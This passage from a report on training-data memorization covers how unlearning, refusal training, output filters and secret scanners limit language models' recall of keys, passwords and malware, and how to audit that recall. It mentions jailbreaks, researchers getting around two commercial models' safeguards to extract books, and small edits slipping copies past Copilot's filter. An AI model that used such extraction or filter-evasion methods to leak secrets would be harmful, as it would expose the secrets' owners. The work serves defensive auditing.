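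A model could not plausibly guess a random key, so a single correct answer would be a leak. According to the researchers, such leaks happen because unlearning often makes the first token of the forgotten answer unlikely but leaves the rest easy to recall. If sampling happens to produce that first token, the model completes the answer with high confidence.

RULE is designed to correct this. In each round, it samples many answers from the current model, adds any that leak facts to the list of texts to forget, and trains again. This brought the leak rate far below that of the model that had never seen the biographies. RULE therefore suppresses even lucky guesses, which is useful in a product but is not evidence that the facts are gone.

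### Traces inside the model

Some researchers look for memorized text in a model's hidden states instead of its output. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish passages the model had memorized from similar passages it had not. They then tested the probe on passages it had not been trained on.

The first experiment used a very small model that always recited one planted sentence. Four of five unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but the probe still classified every case correctly after all five. With a Pythia model of 70 million weights, the probe's accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 after four methods.

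The Pythia result is weaker than it looks. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to find, the best accuracy across several layers still reached about 0.929 in roughly one trial in 20. The model also continued to recite the passages after the researchers removed the probe's signal from its hidden states. The probe shows that some information about whether a passage was memorized survives, but not that anyone could recover the passage.

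*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into text. The decoder reconstructed sensitive content from models that had passed a simpler probe. The method requires access to the hidden states, which people have for a downloaded model but not for an ordinary chatbot.

Rupa and Andy also tried to remove the trace by training the model until the probe's signal no longer separated the two kinds of passage. This made the memorized text less likely and did less damage than the other methods that suppressed recall. But at the deepest layer, a new probe then classified every passage wrongly. Reversing its answers would classify every passage correctly, but an auditor could mistake its accuracy of zero for successful removal.

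These findings matter most for models that people can download and retrain. For a hosted model, hiding a key might be enough if it stays hidden under repeated sampling. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard to access may be enough for safety, but warn that this is difficult to test, because an untried attack may succeed even if all previous ones have failed. Suppressing the output also probably won't satisfy a law that requires the removal of training data, as Bogen and colleagues point out.

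### Refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This can stop a chatbot from reciting a virus when asked, but it is a poor defence against leaking keys. A programmer who asks an assistant to complete a settings file isn't making a harmful request, so the model has no reason to refuse. A code-completion model without chat training may not refuse anything.

Refusal training also leaves the memorized text in place. Rupa and Andy tested a version that teaches a model to say it does not know. On the small Pythia model, the typical probability of a token in the memorized passages fell to about 35% of its previous value. If every token's probability fell by that much, a 20-token string would become about a billion times less likely. But the drop may be concentrated in the first few tokens, in which case the model would easily produce the rest once it had started. The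 probe's accuracy did not change. The training also made the model noticeably worse at predicting other text.

Users can sometimes get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. Researchers have also extracted training text from ChatGPT, so training a model to act as an assistant does not reliably prevent recall.

### Filters for copied text

An output filter checks the model's text before the user sees it. GitHub Copilot, for example, has offered an option to block suggestions that match public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter at that time as blocking suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters. Most API keys are much shorter, so the filter would catch one only if enough of the surrounding code matched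 too.

Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot's filter also missed some copies of public code that had small differences in spacing, capital letters or spelling. Minor changes to the request, of a kind an honest user might make, could also get copies past the filter.

GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter one, called MemFree, for models with public training data. Before the model outputs a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model outputs a different one. This catches copied passages inside otherwise new text, which a filter that compares only complete outputs would miss.

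Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints that always detects a stored run of tokens but occasionally flags one that was never stored. Storing every ten-token run in the Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out runs that occur only once reduces this to 1.6 gigabytes, but the filter could then miss a key that appears only once.

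The MemFree filter made the output of GPT-Neo models much less similar to the training text, but some near-copies remained, many of them lists of numbers. In a separate measurement without the filter, the researchers counted up to twice as many passages as memorized when they accepted close matches instead of requiring exact ones. They caution that their similarity score is imprecise and could overcount or undercount.

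An exact-match filter works well for keys, provided it covers short strings, because a near-copy of a key is useless. A filter for malicious programs would also have to recognise close variants, which would make it block more harmless code, because programs share many standard parts.

### Secret scanners and address checks

A scanner can search the output for anything that looks like a key, without knowing which keys are real. Developers can use the same scanners that they use to clean training data, but these will miss the same kinds of keys in both places.

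False alarms are often harmless here, because many of the key-like strings that models write are invented. But scanners also flag file paths and other random-looking strings that a program may need. Replacing a suspected key with a neutral marker would at least leave the rest of the code usable.

GitGuardian recommends filtering secrets from the output of coding assistants and scanning code before developers save it to a shared project. The company sells such scanners, but scanning has a clear advantage over filtering because it also catches keys that people typed themselves.

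For web addresses, the software has to check blocklists, because general safety filters missed most of the scam addresses in Chen and colleagues' tests.

All of these filters are separate from the model. They protect people who use a hosted service, but someone who runs a downloaded model can switch them off.

### Cancelling the secret

Revoking a memorized key makes it harmless without changing the model, because the model may still output the key but it no longer works. The owner creates a new key, puts it into the programs that need it and cancels the old one.

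Revoking the key makes every copy useless, including those in models that people have already downloaded. If the developer only deletes the key from the public repository and the project's history, copies may remain in public datasets, and GitGuardian warns that someone may still be able to extract it from a model. Unlearning requires a list of the secrets to forget, and a model developer who has such a list could report the secrets to their owners or to the services that issued them, which could then revoke them.

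Getting owners to cancel leaked keys is difficult, and many leave them active for years. An owner may not know that a key has leaked, and cancelling it can break any program that still uses it.

Some secrets are harder to cancel. Nobody can revoke the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone steals it. If the owner of a leaked password used it for several accounts, changing it on one leaves the others exposed.

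Other hazardous strings have only rough equivalents. Hosting companies can take down a malicious server, but its operators may return at another address, as the service behind the 2024 wallet theft seems to have done. Developers can fix the flaw that an exploit uses, which protects people who install the update. Malware that needs no particular flaw has no equivalent, and its source code remains usable for as long as the systems it was written for are in use.

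## How can the recall that remains be measured?

A developer who has cleaned the training data, made the model unlearn some strings and added filters still needs to know how often the model outputs hazardous strings. The measured rate depends on the test as well as the model, so it means little unless the developer also states the prompts, the number of attempts and what counted as a match.

### Designing the audit

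The test strings should come from the model's own training data, including strings that the cleaning software was supposed to remove, since it may have missed some copies. A random sample of the data is a poor source because it would yield few useful test strings. In Truffle's scan of Common Crawl, about one page in a thousand contained a live secret, so a random sample of a million pages would include only about a thousand such pages, and a 50-token test passage taken from one of them would usually miss the secret.

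It is better to draw separate samples of keys, passwords, malicious programs and web addresses, and to include plenty of strings that occur many times in the training data. Recall rates for these samples will be higher than the average for training text, so they are not comparable with rates for random samples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly argues that testing unlearning on random samples underestimates leakage, because models memorize some samples more strongly than others. The paper recommends comparing the unlearned model's behavior on each sample with that of a retrained model.

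Each kind of string also needs matched controls to set the threshold for claiming memorization, and a reference model. Using the model from before the mitigation as the reference shows how much the mitigation changed recall. A model trained without the strings can show how much of the output comes from memory in the first place, but training one costs far more.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* shows why the reference model matters. On one set of Python functions, OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% nearly verbatim, but the reference model completed 1.2%. Most of the apparent recall could therefore be predictable code, or code that the reference model had been trained on from another source.

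The developer should set the prompts, decoding rule, number of attempts and permitted differences from the memorized text before looking at any results. Otherwise they could easily keep adjusting the test until the recall rate looks acceptable. If the product has an output filter, they should run the test with and without it, because people who download the model can switch the filter off.

Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of string. If a model recalls 10 of 100 keys and none of 9,900 web addresses, the pooled rate is only 0.1%, even though the model recalls 10% of the keys. Evaluators should report an exact-match rate for keys, passwords and programs, and a near-verbatim rate for programs as well. The number of strings tested also matters, because a model that recalls none of 300 randomly chosen keys could still recall up to about 1% of the keys in the training data,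 at 95% confidence.

### Greedy tests and token accuracy

The most common test gives the model a 50-token prefix and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 tokens exactly. The test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can miss text that sampling would produce, as it did with the passage from *The Great Gatsby*. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the output diverged there and did not return to the correct text. Sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

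Testing only with prefixes can also miss recall. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) examined two diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on known text, the models reproduced up to three times as many passages exactly when they saw text on both sides of the gap as when they saw the same amount of text before it. Most language models write from left to right and can't use later text this way, but an auditor can't assume that prefix tests suit every new type of model.

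Token accuracy is the share of tokens that the model gets right. It detects partial memory, so it is useful for checking whether unlearning is having any effect. But it is a poor measure of harm, because a 20-token key with one wrong token scores 95% and doesn't work. An average score of 50% could come from a model that recites half the keys perfectly or from one that gets half of every key right, and only the first model reveals any complete keys. This is one reason passing CodeEraser's forgetting threshold doesn't show that a key is gone.

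Some versions of the test also supply the correct preceding tokens at every step, which prevents the model's mistakes from accumulating as they would in real output.

### Exposure

Developers can use canaries to measure how readily their training process memorizes secrets, without using any real ones. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a score for this called exposure. The developer chooses a format, such as a sentence ending in a nine-digit number, fills it with a random value and plants it in the training data. After training, software ranks all the possible values by the probability the model gives them. The score is

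exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible values. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its exposure is 13.29 if it ranks first, 6.64 if it ranks 100th and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. A code that the model has not memorized is equally likely to have any rank, so about half of such codes score below 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the values in the model's order.

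The researchers measured exposure in Smart Compose, a Google feature that finishes sentences in emails. They planted random phrases up to 10,000 times in training data of about a billion sequences. The highest exposure was only about 10, which puts a phrase in the top thousandth of comparable phrases but not necessarily near the very top.

Exposure measures a string's rank among candidates, not the chance that the model will output it. In another of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a planted number ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model assigned the highest probability to the wrong first digit. Greedy decoding would have missed the number, although a user who already knew enough of its digits could have recovered the rest. An audit should therefore report exact recovery as well as exposure.

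Realistic keys have far too many possible values to rank, so testers compare the canary with a random sample. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes with 2^43 possible values and compared each with 19,999 others. A code that ranked above all of them received the top score of 14.29, but hundreds of millions of untested codes could still have ranked above it. A full ranking would have had a top score of 43. Carlini and colleagues also tried estimating the rank by fitting a curve to the sampled scores. This can give scores above the sample's maximum, but it assumes the curve still holds for extremely unlikely values.

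Canaries have to be added to the data before training, so they can't be used to audit a finished model. They also show how training affects recall of planted strings, not whether the model memorized a particular leaked key. The results depend on how many copies of each canary there are, when they appear in training, and the other canaries in the data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing a model with the secret visible in the input, with it hidden, and with a different secret in its place. They did this with models that could see the secret code in the input during training. When they substituted a new code, the models copied it 100% of the time in a banking task and 91.2% of the time in a task with screenshots. An auditor could run the same check on a coding assistant by changing the key in an open file.

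### The number of attempts

Users and attackers can ask a model more than once. If a string has a generation probability of p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance of success and about 30,000 give a 95% chance. To find the query budget needed for a chosen chance of success P, a tester can rearrange the formula:

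n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

Hayes and colleagues call this approach probabilistic extraction. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate p directly, without making the 30,000 attempts. The researchers checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with it. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same measure.

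Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a standard query budget, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. One option is to estimate how many queries an attacker could make and require that extracting the string take more than that. A hosted service can limit queries, but nobody can limit them on a downloaded model.

Secrets require many samples because an attacker can test whether each candidate works, so one success among thousands of wrong answers is enough. Accidental leaks also accumulate across users. If a million users each sent a prompt for which p is 0.0001, about 100 would receive the string.

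The formula applies to one string and one prompt, and it can be badly wrong when applied to an average across many prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested an open model called Comma with about 1,000 prefixes, ten times each. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 2.15% of outputs. From that average, the formula predicts that 19.5% of prefixes would succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only 3.1% did. Those few prefixes succeeded about seven times out of ten on average, so more attempts added little.

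A tester who sees only a model's outputs has to estimate p, the probability that one attempt reproduces the string, by sampling. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no hits, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.1% (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). This is weak assurance for a secret, because a string with p = 0.01% would still produce no hits about 74% of the time.

If a model is tested once on each of 3,000 randomly sampled strings and reproduces none of them, its average success rate for strings of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But it could still reproduce a few strings outside the sample every time.

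When there are some hits, Reisizadeh and colleagues offer a way to estimate the risk for a smaller budget. The tester draws n outputs, counts the c outputs that contain the string, and calculates the chance that a random selection of k outputs includes at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 hits in 200 outputs, the estimate for 50 attempts is 44%. Putting the observed 1% into the simpler formula gives 39%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The researchers found that about 200 outputs gave stable estimates. This method can't estimate the risk for a budget larger than the number of outputs drawn.

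### Near-verbatim copies

In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues estimated how much memorized text exact-match tests fail to detect. They tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The near-verbatim tests allowed an output to differ from the original by up to five token insertions, deletions or replacements. The probabilistic tests counted a passage as extracted if the matching outputs had a combined probability of at least 0.001.

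| Share of passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic test | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test found about four times as much recall as the strictest. Rates for articles newer than the training data stayed near zero, so predictable text does not explain the difference.

The combined probability of a passage's near-copies is hard to calculate because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two places. Estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably by sampling takes about 100,000 outputs per passage. The researchers instead used a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the results that were close enough to the passage. This takes about as much computation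 as generating 20 outputs. The search can miss near-copies but never overcounts them, so the true rate could be higher than 2.57%.

Near-copies mattered even more for *The Great Gatsby*. With the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, 1,606 passages reached the 0.001 threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact passage had a probability of zero under the decoding rule. Typical differences from the exact text included the spacing around punctuation.

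The number of edits only roughly indicates whether a near-copy of a malicious program works. Changing one token can break a program, while renaming a variable throughout takes many edits and doesn't affect what the program does. An audit of malicious code should therefore report recall rates for several limits on the number of edits.

### Memorized but not extractable

A model can memorize a text that nobody could realistically get it to output. In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They divided the book into overlapping 50-token passages and calculated the probability that the model would output each one when given the 50 tokens before it. As a control, they used a newer book by the same author, with quotations of older texts removed. None of the remaining passages in the control book had a probability above 10^-21.

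Passages above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of the book. But a passage with a probability of 10^-21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of one exact copy, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Passages with a 95% chance of appearing exactly within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% with up to five edits allowed.

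Cooper and colleagues propose two conditions for extractable memorization. The string's probability must exceed the threshold set by matched controls, and a fixed procedure must be nearly certain to produce the string within a realistic number of queries. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10^-20 meets only the first condition.

The 12.3% figure is based on a budget of 100,000 attempts for each passage, and the tester supplies the real preceding text every time. Someone without the book therefore could not recover an eighth of it with 100,000 requests in total. The memorized share also varies a lot between books. It was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no memorization.

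The distinction is even sharper for random keys. Since the probabilities of all possible 32-character keys can't add up to more than 1, a new random key has an average probability of at most about 4 × 10^-58. A real key with a probability of 10^-21 would be clear evidence of memorization, yet the model would practically never print it after that prompt. For a hosted model, the rate of recall within a realistic budget is the more useful measure of risk. For a model that people can download and retrain, the developer should report both this rate and the string's probability, because further training could make a stored string easier to extract.

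### Deployed models

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's training data or calculate the probabilities they need, so they have to infer from the output alone both that a text was in the data and that the model memorized it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did this with four deployed models and thirteen books in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

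Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models and the researchers mainly report the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result doesn't show whether it had memorized the rest.

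Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages in which at least 100 words matched the book in the same order, with only small gaps between them. This is stricter than the usual 50-token test, which requires about 38 words. Retelling the story did not count, so GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* even though it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. As a control, they tried a novel published after the training data of all four models ended, and the procedure failed at the first step. One control book is a small check, but coincidence can't explain matches that ran to thousands of words.

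A similar standard could work for malicious programs with distinctive code, but not for keys, which are far shorter than 100 words.

The study also shows that safeguards on a deployed product do not always prevent long verbatim recall. However, it does not estimate recall of malware, because the researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily.

### Recall figures in model reports

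Some developers publish recall rates when they release a model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test on more than 700,000 training documents, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The Gemini 2 models memorized long text at a much lower rate than earlier models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar decline for Google's open models. It also found that near-verbatim recall was about 24 times as common as exact recall on average, so exact matching alone would have missed about 96% of the recall. *VaultGemma* attributes the decline in the Gemma family to changes in design and training recipe. Those changes can't explain why the VaultGemma model showed no recall, because it used Gemma 2's older design and recipe.

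Google also found no personal information in the text that the Gemini 2 models recalled. That is encouraging, but the reported rates are for long passages drawn from across the training data, not for keys or malicious code. The test is badly suited to short secrets. If a 20-token key sits inside a 50-token suffix, the model must also reproduce the other 30 tokens exactly for the key to count. A model that printed the right key but changed a comment next to it would be scored as recalling nothing. For an audit of secrets, the tested suffix should contain only the key.

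### Why a failed test does not prove absence

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that memorized data are in the model whether or not anyone can extract them. A test can fail to extract them because the tester used the wrong prefix or made too few attempts, or because the model refused. In the OLMo tests, for example, one of the six ways of asking produced nearly all the keys.

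A score below the control threshold doesn't prove that no recall remains. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low risk under one test doesn't show that the risk is low under another.

A developer can still make a useful claim by limiting it to what the test covered. For example, the developer could report that none of 3,000 known keys had more than a 5% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts when the model was prompted with the code that preceded that key in training. The claim would not apply to other keys or other prompts.

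Stronger evidence that a model has not memorized a string has to come from outside the test, such as a complete record showing that a random key was never in the training data. A single confirmed recall, however, shows that a mitigation failed for that string.

### Handling recovered secrets

Auditing a model for real secrets creates a risk, because the list of test strings may contain working keys. It is safest to test with planted keys that never gave access to anything, or with revoked ones. A revoked key tests a model's memory as well as a live one, since revoking a key doesn't change the model. A developer who finds live keys in the training data can report them and test recall after their owners have revoked them.

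If the test has to include live keys, software can compare hashes, or scrambled versions, of the keys so that nobody has to read the keys themselves. The tester stores the hashes of the known keys, hashes every key-like string in the model's output and looks for matches. Working backwards from a hash to a long random key is practically impossible.

This is less safe for passwords because someone who steals the list could hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches. Mixing a secret value into every hash prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

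Hashes also can't replace the original text in every test. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so hashes don't detect near-verbatim copies, and calculating a generation probability requires running the string itself through the model. Tests that need the original text should take place on an isolated computer that saves only the scores. This includes tests of recall of malicious programs, which the tester can compare as text without running them.

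Software should mask any secrets in the output before saving it to a log. Researchers who publish examples should also mask or leave out distinctive code around a key, because readers could search for it and find the original file.

A tester should not log in with a stranger's key to see whether it works. The company that issued the key can test it and revoke it, and the owner should hear about it immediately. Model developers may need longer to fix the underlying problem. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. That delay is reasonable for a flaw in a model but too long for a live key, which someone else could find and use in the meantime.
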